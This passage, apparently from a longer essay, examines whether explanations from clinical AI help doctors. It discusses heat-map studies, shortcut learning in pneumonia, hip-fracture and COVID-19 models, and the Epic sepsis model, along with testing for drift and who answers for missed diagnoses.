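Gaube and colleagues report that the marks reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. This supports Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard's argument that doctors may fail to use an accurate system they don't understand. The size of the marks' benefit is less clear. Yesil reports that correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, which would raise an accuracy of 80% to 88%. But this figure compares marked predictions with no AI at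 all, so it includes the benefit of the advice itself, and it leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong.

### Can an explanation expose bad advice?

Supporters of explanations hope that a doctor will notice when a system has relied on the wrong thing, as Pomerleau noticed that his network was steering by the grass. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 JAMA study by giving clinicians advice from deliberately biased models, with or without heat maps. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, list it among studies relevant to whether explanations reduce over-reliance. They report that some of these studies found a benefit, while others found that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance or even increased it.

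AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, then with AI and heat maps. The researchers found that the radiologists often followed the AI when it was wrong. But with only six readers, one or two unusually trusting people could strongly affect the result.

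A heat map can reveal that a model relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. But if the model responds to a scanner fault that appears over the lung, the doctor may mistake the highlighted area for disease.

A plain warning may sometimes work better than an explanation. Vicente and Matute asked students to diagnose an invented disease from the colours of cells, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Students told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its mistakes less often than students told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. But in another of their experiments, students who received a warning and used the AI still made more errors than students who worked without it.

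The students had no medical training, and the AI's errors were meant to be easy to notice. But even training in AI may not protect doctors from its errors. According to Sánchez, in one trial a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had learned about AI's strengths and weaknesses.

### Confidence without accuracy

Doctors often say that explanations make them more confident, but this doesn't show that they decide better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found higher confidence without a significant gain in accuracy. In a study of sepsis treatment described in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, clinicians found an AI more useful and felt more confident when it listed the features behind its recommendation, but their ratings don't show that they chose better treatments.

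He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, found a similar pattern among senior doctors. Their system recommends an insulin dose and lists the items in the patient's file that influenced it, including pairs that matter together. Junior doctors chose doses more accurately with the system's help, while senior doctors changed very little. Both groups became more confident. The team had also adjusted the explanations until the explanations agreed with guidelines and with a panel of three experts. This may make them reassuring, but it doesn't ensure that they describe how the model chose the dose.

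More confidence is useful if it goes with correct answers. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis can order another test or ask a colleague, but one who is wrongly confident probably won't. So researchers should also measure whether doctors are more confident about the cases they get right.

Xu and colleagues measured the correlation between the primary care doctors' confidence and their accuracy. It was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, where 1 would be a perfect match. Written explanations thus helped doctors judge how far to trust their own answers, even though they seemed to improve accuracy less than plain predictions did. Among members of the public, however, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

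### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between studies is probably due to chance. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies in their review as having a low risk of bias. They automatically gave the worst rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians, such as the one on mammograms. Some of the studies they reviewed asked for opinions without comparing explanations with anything. Even larger experiments can have small groups. Xu and colleagues divided 153 doctors among eight combinations of explanation and order, or about 19 doctors in each.

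The type of explanation also seems to matter. Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations using similar cases or named medical concepts improved both opinions and performance in several studies, while the effect of heat maps on decisions was less clear. The melanoma system that named features fits this pattern. But in Xu and colleagues' experiment, similar images misled the public slightly more than heat maps did, so showing examples doesn't by itself protect people from wrong advice.

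An explanation is most useful if checking it takes less work than solving the case without it. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, but not when they were just as hard. A mark on a brain scan shows a radiologist where to look for blood, and she can often see whether it is there. Checking a page of reasoning about a rare disease may require as much knowledge as diagnosing the disease. This could help explain why the marks worked fairly well, although nobody has compared the two kinds of explanation on the same cases.

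Experience has no consistent effect on how much explanations help clinicians. The insulin system helped junior doctors more, perhaps because they had more to learn. In a preprint, Chanda and colleagues report no correlation between dermatologists' experience and their gain from explanations. Spitzer and colleagues found broadly similar effects in radiologists with more and less than 12 years of experience. Xu and colleagues found a larger difference between doctors and the public, but the two groups did different tasks.

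Timing may change how people use an explanation. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, so that it can't anchor their thinking. When primary care doctors saw written explanations first, the share who counted as deferential rose by 19 percentage points, or roughly four doctors in a group of about 19. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which computer suggestions helped doctors only if they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis. Both effects are plausible, since a doctor who has already decided may be less likely to accept a suggestion, whether it is right or wrong. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the order made no difference to final accuracy.

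The average effect of explanations depends on how often the AI's advice is wrong. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people performed with AI. People may have ignored the explanations, or the explanations may have persuaded them to accept more advice, both right and wrong, so that the gains and losses cancelled out. A hospital would need to know which, because in the second case the balance would change if its model were less accurate than those tested.

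### From test cases to patients

Almost all of these experiments used vignettes, which are short test cases on a screen. The primary care doctors had only a photograph, with no medical history or physical exam. In a clinic, a doctor who doubts the AI can question the patient or order a biopsy, which may correct a mistake that would be final in a vignette. Doctors in a clinic also face interruptions, fatigue and the threat of lawsuits, any of which could change how much attention they pay to an explanation.

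Vignettes are also a poor guide to habits. A dermatologist who looks at 16 images for a study knows that someone is checking her answers. After a thousand cases in which the AI was nearly always right, she might stop reading its explanations. In a study Sánchez describes, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused the fall. Still, it raises the possibility that doctors who use AI lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes, and an experiment with a few dozen cases could not detect that loss.

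Trials in real care have mostly tested whether AI helps, without isolating the effect of explanations. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also describes, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their workload fell by 44%. This is strong evidence for that system, but it doesn't show whether any explanation contributed to the result. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for imaging at the bedside and in similar settings. Fifteen did not mention explanations, and none of the 20 tested whether explanations influenced doctors' decisions.

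A trial could fill this gap by giving some clinics a model with explanations and others the same model without them. Researchers would need about 3,000 diagnoses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain like the one among dermatologists, from 79.9% to 82.7%. They would need more if each doctor contributed many diagnoses. They would probably need even more to learn whether the explanations made patients healthier, because many wrong diagnoses do no lasting harm.

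## Can testing find faults that no one can see inside the model?

London would let doctors rely on an opaque model that has passed the right tests. This is safe only if the tests can reveal faults that nobody can find by inspecting the model. Researchers have found that several medical models used the wrong information, predicted the wrong thing or failed in new hospitals. These models had usually done well on an ordinary accuracy test, and a different test exposed the fault.

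### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) trained a deep network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

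The first figure was high largely because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH. This AUC is based on pairs of one ill and one well patient. In about 73% of the pairs, the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the well one is from NIH. A program that gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher score, without using any information about the lungs, gets all of these right. About 25% of pairs come from a single hospital, and the program gets half of those right by chance. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.125, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a program and got 0.861. When all the patients came from one hospital, so that the hospital couldn't be used to tell them apart, their network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

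A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray, was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two hospitals. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because in a typical NIH X-ray, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether the pneumonia network exploited such differences, the team built training sets with the same number of X-rays from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

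| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the shortcut became more useful, the internal result improved and the external one got worse. A developer who relied on internal validation would have picked the worst of these models. The figures for Indiana have wide margins of error because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

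External validation exposed the fault using only the network's scores. The heat maps helped to explain it, but Zech and colleagues had to look through the X-rays themselves to discover that images from Mount Sinai's emergency department were stored with black and white reversed. The emergency department and the wards also used scanners from different manufacturers. A network could distinguish the two departments perfectly, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a hospital that trains and tests a model entirely on its own patients can have the same problem.

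### Matching patients to disable a shortcut

A tester can also look for shortcuts without data from a second hospital. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, including Joel Dudley of the Deep Patient team, trained a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78 (*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, 2019). From the same images, other networks could predict which scanner had taken the X-ray (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Such facts about a patient's care predicted fractures better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89.

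The team then changed the test patients, comparing those with a fracture to a group who had no fracture but were similar in other ways. If both groups are equally likely to have had a priority order, recognising one no longer helps a network tell them apart.

| What the two groups had in common | AUC of the fracture network |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
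| Also scanner, order priority and other facts about care | 0.52 |

With full matching, the network did no better than guessing. An earlier hip fracture network by Gale and colleagues passed the test, keeping its AUC of 0.99 after matching. But there were fewer variables to match, and the network might have used a shortcut that nobody had recorded.

Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a doctor who combines a network's score with what she knows about the patient, unaware that the score already reflects some of the same facts. This is the reconciliation problem that Hatherley and colleagues describe. The simulated doctor had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that received the image and the patient's details together, and 0.79 for the details alone. Counting some facts twice therefore lowered the AUC, but the simulated doctor still did better with the network than without it.

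### Shortcuts that work in every hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) points out that these groups had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. In one common arrangement, the positive images came from journal articles and websites, and the negative ones from the NIH. Any difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly, even an arrow drawn on a published figure. When DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such networks and tested them on X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

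To find out why, the team first made heat maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The team also trained a program to redraw negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones. It changed the lungs roughly as a radiologist would expect, but also changed the markers and borders. Finally, the team swapped the side markers between positive and negative images. The networks' estimates shifted toward the class of image the new marker came from, and shifted more than when the team swapped random patches of the same size.

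Some shortcuts survive external validation. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both the old and the new hospital, a network that recognises a patient's sex will do better than chance in both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex in X-rays from outside hospitals. They conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use.

Their experiments support a weaker claim. The heat maps suggested what to test, which saved the researchers from guessing, but the evidence came from the drop in performance on Spanish data and from swapping the markers. Neither test requires access to a network's weights. Heat maps are also poorly suited to detecting whether a network relies on sex, because signs of sex may be spread across the whole image. Matching men with men and women with women would be a more direct test.

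Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that could be even harder to catch. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Because hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the network might pass external tests at any of them. It could still miss a collapsed lung in someone who has just arrived at the emergency department and has no tube. Testing the network only on untreated patients would reveal this, but somebody would have to think of doing so.

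### Predicting cost instead of illness

A model can also do exactly what its makers designed it to do and still serve patients badly. US health systems use commercial programs to choose people with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program that predicted the cost of each patient's care. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that White people have better access to care, so they tend to get more treatment and cost more than equally sick people from racial minorities.

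Suppose two people are equally ill, but one will receive $10,000 of treatment next year and the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, will receive $6,000. A program predicts both amounts correctly. If the health system offers help to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only the first person gets it.

An ordinary accuracy test would find nothing wrong here, even if it were run separately for each race. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the predictions of cost were equally good for Black and White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness instead of cost. They calculated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

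Chicago Booth reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health, which reduced one measure of the bias by 86%.

The program's makers could have found the fault by asking what it predicted, without seeing how it combined its inputs or explaining any of its scores. A fully readable formula for cost would have had the same fault, and its terms might all have looked sensible. As in the asthma case, the predictions were correct for the data but unsuitable for the decision.

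### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

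Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays, yet it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis.

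The choice of sepsis definition explains part of the difference. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise.

The timing of the scores also matters. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later Michigan study that analysed the scores of 77,000 patients and varied how late in the hospital stay a score could count.

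| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection. Before doctors ordered them, the model was barely better than chance at predicting sepsis. Much of its apparent accuracy seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Much of Deep Patient's accuracy may likewise reflect what doctors already suspected.

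The first version of the Epic model was a form of logistic regression that used antibiotics as a predictor, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its complexity did not make it opaque. A doctor who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs could have guessed that the model would often flag sepsis late. But the model was proprietary, so secrecy was probably the bigger obstacle for outsiders.

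Its results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common.

### A more opaque version does better

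Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are harder to follow than logistic regression, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. When the team counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, all signs that they suspected sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

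This shows that a more opaque model can depend less on doctors' suspicions than a simpler one, and that testing can detect the difference. Opacity may not be the reason the model improved, because Epic also changed how it built the model and let hospitals adapt it.

The tests also showed that hospitals needed different cut-offs to catch the same share of sepsis cases. To catch 60%, the University of Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A hospital that used another's cut-off could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. At the cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study did not measure whether using the model reduced deaths.

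In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested the second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system and hid its scores from clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis the hospitals had used to train the model, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other standard definitions.

But about two thirds of those encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of them involved sepsis. Among people admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. As with the pneumonia network, mixing groups with very different rates of disease raised the overall AUC. Here the model may have been recognising real signs of illness rather than a shortcut, but a hospital that wants warnings about its admitted patients should still look at the lower figure.

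The overall AUC also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order, although a measure based on precision improved. The AUC did not fall when they used the first culture or antibiotic order as the cutoff instead. A tester who had checked only cultures and antibiotics would have missed the drop.

### Two systems that did well in trials

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the eye and gives a result without a doctor interpreting them. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging, as would be likely in ordinary use. Specialists at an independent centre used more detailed images to judge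 who had the disease.

Among the 819 people whose results the team could fully analyse, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. Such a trial can expose many faults that a test on old photographs would miss, including blurred pictures taken by inexperienced staff. The trial measured accuracy, but not whether fewer people lost their sight. The system is only partly opaque. It first detects known signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages, and then combines them, much like the concept-based networks that Rudin favours.

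The Swedish MASAI trial went further by comparing two ways of running a screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and rated each mammogram's risk, so that one radiologist could read most of them and two could read those with the highest risk. Radiologists with AI found more cancers and had much less reading to do.

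Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. If screening with AI finds dangerous tumours that radiologists would otherwise miss, the number of interval cancers should fall. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to results published in The Lancet in 2026. The margin of error for this difference ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial showed that AI support was not much worse than standard reading, but not that it reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was the same.

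Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared before the next screening. Some may have been slow-growing tumours that the next round would have found, and others may have been harmless. Later rounds could help distinguish these, because finding cancers early should leave fewer to find next time.

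The trial didn't require anyone to explain how the AI rated a mammogram. But it tested the AI together with radiologists, so its results can't justify letting the AI work alone.

### Drift and how to detect it

A model that passes a trial can become less accurate later, which researchers call drift. This can happen when a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients. It can also happen when the link between a finding and a disease changes, as in Véliz and colleagues' example of the toxic factory that closes.

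The quickest check is to monitor the model's inputs and alerts, because it doesn't require knowing which patients fell ill. If a laboratory starts reporting a test in different units, the average value will jump overnight. If a model that flagged 5% of patients in January flags 12% in March, someone should investigate, although the cause may simply be a wave of influenza.

Once outcomes are known, the hospital can compare them with the predictions. If a model gives 1,000 patients an average risk of 4%, about 40 of them should fall ill. If 80 do, the estimates are too low. The AUC might not reveal this, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the ranking can stay the same when everyone's risk doubles.

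A fall in accuracy can also be hard to distinguish from chance. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's AUC for each week of their study and detected no drift over about five and a half months. Their nine hospitals had roughly 240 sepsis cases a week. By a standard approximation, the weekly AUC at a hospital with 20 cases a week would vary by about 0.09 in either direction by chance, so a real fall of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed.

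Doctors' responses to a model's warnings can also make its test results misleading. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and doctors prevent this in 30 of them. The records then show that only 10 of the 100 deteriorated, so the model appears to have a precision of 10% instead of 40%. Retraining it on these records could lead it to rate such patients as low-risk, just as the pneumonia models treated asthma as protective.

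The opposite can happen with sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt doctors to do both, which helps make the alert correct. The team found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after hospitals adopted the new model, which suggests that this effect was small. A hospital could measure both problems by hiding the scores of a random group of patients, but its doctors might not accept withholding warnings that could save lives.

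### How often anyone runs these tests

Few authorised devices have evidence comparable to the MASAI trial, and Lunde's search found only 3 that researchers had evaluated on patient outcomes. Some of the rest may be accurate, but doctors have little way of knowing whether using them helps patients.

Hospitals could fill part of the gap by testing models on their own patients. A national survey by Paige Nong and colleagues, published in 2025, found that 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on local data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to do so. The hospitals reported this themselves, and their answers don't show how thorough the checks were. A hospital might have calculated an AUC for the whole stay, for example, which would have made the first Epic model look good.

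A bad result doesn't always stop hospitals from using a model. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations used the second version of its sepsis model and more than 100 still used the first.

Small hospitals may be unable to check a model quickly. A hospital with two sepsis cases a week would need about nine months of records to measure an AUC of 0.89 to within 0.05. It could combine its data with data from similar hospitals, but a model that works well on average might still fail at one of them.

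## Who answers for a result no one can explain?

Even a well-tested system will be wrong about some patients. A patient harmed by a mistake may want someone to tell her how it happened, admit any fault and try to prevent it from happening again. A machine can't do any of this. Some people argue that opacity also stops the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer from answering for the mistake, since none of them knows why the system made it.

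### One missed cancer

Suppose a hospital buys an opaque system to help its radiologists read screening mammograms. The system rates one woman's scan as low-risk. A radiologist looks at the scan, agrees, and tells her all is well. Ten months later the woman finds a lump. A specialist goes back to the old scan and can faintly see the tumour.

Before selling the system, its maker had tested it on scans from 1,000 women with breast cancer, with these (invented) results:

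| Breast tissue | Women with cancer | Cancers flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dense | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Less dense | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Dense tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide a tumour. The maker published only the system's overall detection rate of 90%. The woman in this case has very dense breasts, so the system had about a 30% chance of missing her cancer, three times the 10% that the published rate suggests.

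The hospital could have noticed a problem too. Of its patients with breast cancer, 40% have very dense breasts, twice the share in the maker's test. The system would therefore catch only about 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 95% = 85% of cancers there. Testing the system on the hospital's old scans would probably have shown this, but the hospital relied on the maker's figure.

| | What they knew | What they could have checked | What the woman can ask them |
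|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | The results for each type of breast tissue | Whether the system also did worse on other groups or other scanners | Why did you publish only the average? |
| Hospital | The published 90% | The system's accuracy on its own patients | Why did you buy it without a local test, and what did you tell your radiologists? |
| Radiologist | The low rating, the scan and the published 90% | The scan itself, before seeing the rating, and any earlier mammograms | What did you see, and did you look before or after the system's rating? |

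Nobody can say why the system gave this scan a low rating. But all the questions in the last column can be answered without understanding the network's weights. More than one party may be at fault. If the maker had published the results for dense breasts, the hospital might have told its radiologists to consider an ultrasound for women who have them. The radiologist could also have ordered one herself, because she could see that the tissue was dense.

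A button that explained the rating might not have helped her. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician said they might click for an explanation if the system's estimate didn't match their own feeling about the patient, but probably wouldn't if the two agreed. A radiologist with the same habit probably wouldn't have opened the explanation here, because she and the system made the same mistake.

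### Does opacity leave nobody answerable?

Philosophers call the supposed absence of anyone who can fairly answer for a machine's mistake a "responsibility gap". Applied to the missed cancer, the argument runs:

1. A person is to blame for a mistake only if she could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. Nobody could foresee that the system would misjudge this scan, because nobody can follow how it judges scans.
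3. The radiologist couldn't tell whether to overrule the system, because it gave her no reasons to examine.
4. So nobody is to blame, and it would be unfair to make anyone answer for the mistake.

Step 2 is true of this particular scan, but people can foresee a kind of mistake without knowing when it will happen. A drug company may know that one patient in 1,000 will have a dangerous reaction without knowing which patient or why, and doctors would still expect a warning. The maker of the mammogram system likewise knew that it missed three in ten cancers in very dense breasts.

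*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable. Some of them defend a stronger version of step 3, arguing that clinicians have to answer for the mistakes of a system they can't interpret, but can't justify going against it because it offers no reasoning for them to refute.

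Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician doesn't have to refute the system, because its output is only one part of her assessment. This is convincing for the missed cancer. If the radiologist had noticed a suspicious shadow, that would have been reason enough to order an ultrasound, whatever the system's rating. It is less convincing when the system raises an alarm about a scan that looks normal to her. She then has no finding of her own to weigh against the alarm, and she can defend ignoring it only if she knows how often such alarms are false.

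Step 4 treats being to blame and having to answer as the same thing. Suppose the maker had published all its results, the hospital had tested the system, and the radiologist had studied the scan first and ordered an ultrasound, which showed nothing. The woman's cancer would still have gone undetected. Blackman and Veerapen point out that good decisions can lead to bad outcomes, so they would judge a clinician by whether she made the decision in a reasonable way. Nobody is to blame in this version, but all three can still tell the woman what they knew and did. They can't tell her why the system missed her tumour, though a radiologist working alone might not be able to say why she had missed it either.

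The reply works less well for faults that nobody thought to look for. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network that detects chest tubes, which are used to treat collapsed lungs, instead of the collapsed lungs themselves. Before anyone had thought of this fault, a maker could answer only for how thoroughly it had searched for faults. A maker that sells such a network today without testing it on untreated patients has less of an excuse.

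### Consulting a system without obeying it

Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus in the 34 publications, and no trend towards one over time. They see a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, which make decisions without a clinician, but not against every tool that lacks an explanation. Their main ethical reason is fairness. If an opaque system alone decides who gets a scarce treatment, a patient who is turned down can't understand the decision or appeal against it. If a clinician decides after consulting the system, the patient can ask for the clinician's reasons and challenge them.

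They defend such consultation by considering two cases. If the clinician has other information to base a decision on, she can weigh the system's treatment recommendation against it and explain her own reasoning to the patient. If she has none, she couldn't assess an explanation anyway and would have to rely on evidence that the system works.

A doctor may not know which of two cancer drugs will suit a patient better, but she can still recognise a bad reason for choosing one. If an explanation showed that an AI system's recommendation depended on which scanner the hospital had used, she would have grounds to doubt it.

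Blackman and Veerapen reject the comparison between opaque systems and MRI scanners, because the radiologists who interpret the images understand the physics. They prefer to compare opaque systems with clinical guidelines. They write that about half of the recommendations in guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors routinely consult guidelines and remain free to depart from them.

But a guideline at least states whom it applies to. If it recommends a drug for people over 65 with diabetes, a doctor can check whether her patient fits that description, and she may notice that he also has a kidney disease the guideline doesn't mention. An opaque system gives her a recommendation for this patient without the rule behind it, so she can't easily tell whether his kidney disease was factored in.

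Blackman and Veerapen also argue that a demand for explanations can never improve accuracy. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the best model overall. The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost, if any. The argument also compares the best possible models, whereas a developer has to choose among the few she has built, using the data she has. In the pneumonia case, a model that kept the asthma rule would probably have scored higher on old records than one without it, and people found the rule because they could read it. A demand for readable models can therefore lead a developer to choose a better one.

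The distinction between autonomous and supervised systems depends on what the supervisor does. Ankolekar (2026) cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions drew radiologists reading mammograms towards the wrong diagnosis, however experienced they were. Ankolekar warns that a clinician who has already deferred to a system may give the patient its conclusion instead of an independent assessment. In the missed cancer case, the radiologist might sincerely say that she looked and saw nothing suspicious, although she would have seen the tumour if the system hadn't rated the scan low-risk.

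The hospital and the radiologist both have to answer for this. The hospital decides how many scans she reads in an hour and whether she sees the rating before recording her own opinion. It could also test its radiologists' independence by occasionally giving them old scans with a deliberately wrong rating. If they nearly always agreed with the rating, the hospital would in effect be running an autonomous system, and Blackman and Veerapen's objection to autonomous black boxes would apply.

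### Institutional explanations

In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) propose that the institutions behind a system should explain themselves. An institutional explanation for clinicians covers what the designers wanted the system to do, the assumptions and values they built into it, how they worked with its intended users, how well it performs in ordinary practice, and when the next audit is due. They think accuracy figures and heat maps mean little to a clinician without this background.

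One of their examples is a Google system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs. It was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred images. Many photographs taken in real clinics were blurred or dark, and the system often couldn't read them, which made extra work for the nurses. A clinic given an account of how the developers had tested the system would have known to check its own photographs first.

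An explanation that was good enough when a hospital adopted a system can also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an Epic model that nobody had independently tested to predict which patients would deteriorate. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at first, because the alternatives were hearsay and unreviewed studies. Eight months later, the virus and the people catching it had changed, and doctors knew far more about the disease. Theunissen and Browning argue that by then hospitals could no longer justify relying on the model without an independent test. A hospital therefore has to answer for continuing to use a system as well as for buying it.

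Doctors may need such an account even for devices they understand. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. Its makers tested the technology mainly on white people, and a 2020 study found that it often overestimated oxygen levels in people with darker skin. The physics was well known, but doctors also needed to know who had taken part in the tests.

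Hatherley and others have asked whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it. Theunissen and Browning's proposal suggests that clinicians would rely on the machine because they trust the people responsible for it. Theunissen and Browning borrow a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. A patient accepts the consent form for delicate surgery because she already trusts medicine, with its long training, certification and oversight by colleagues, not because the form reassures her.

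If a document reassures only people who already trust the institution, a maker can't earn trust just by publishing one. The maker in the missed cancer case could have written a detailed account of its design process and still left out the results for dense breasts, so clinicians would need an independent auditor to check the account.

Theunissen and Browning also go too far when they say a readable system probably wouldn't have helped the doctors in the asthma case. They are right that seeing asthma listed as a protective factor doesn't explain why it appears protective. But a readable rule led the researchers to ask about treatment.

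A friend of one of the two philosophers had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy that removed her cancer. A system then predicted that another round would make a recurrence much less likely. Her doctors pressed her to have it, but couldn't tell her how the system was trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, when it was last evaluated, or what factors the prediction was based on.

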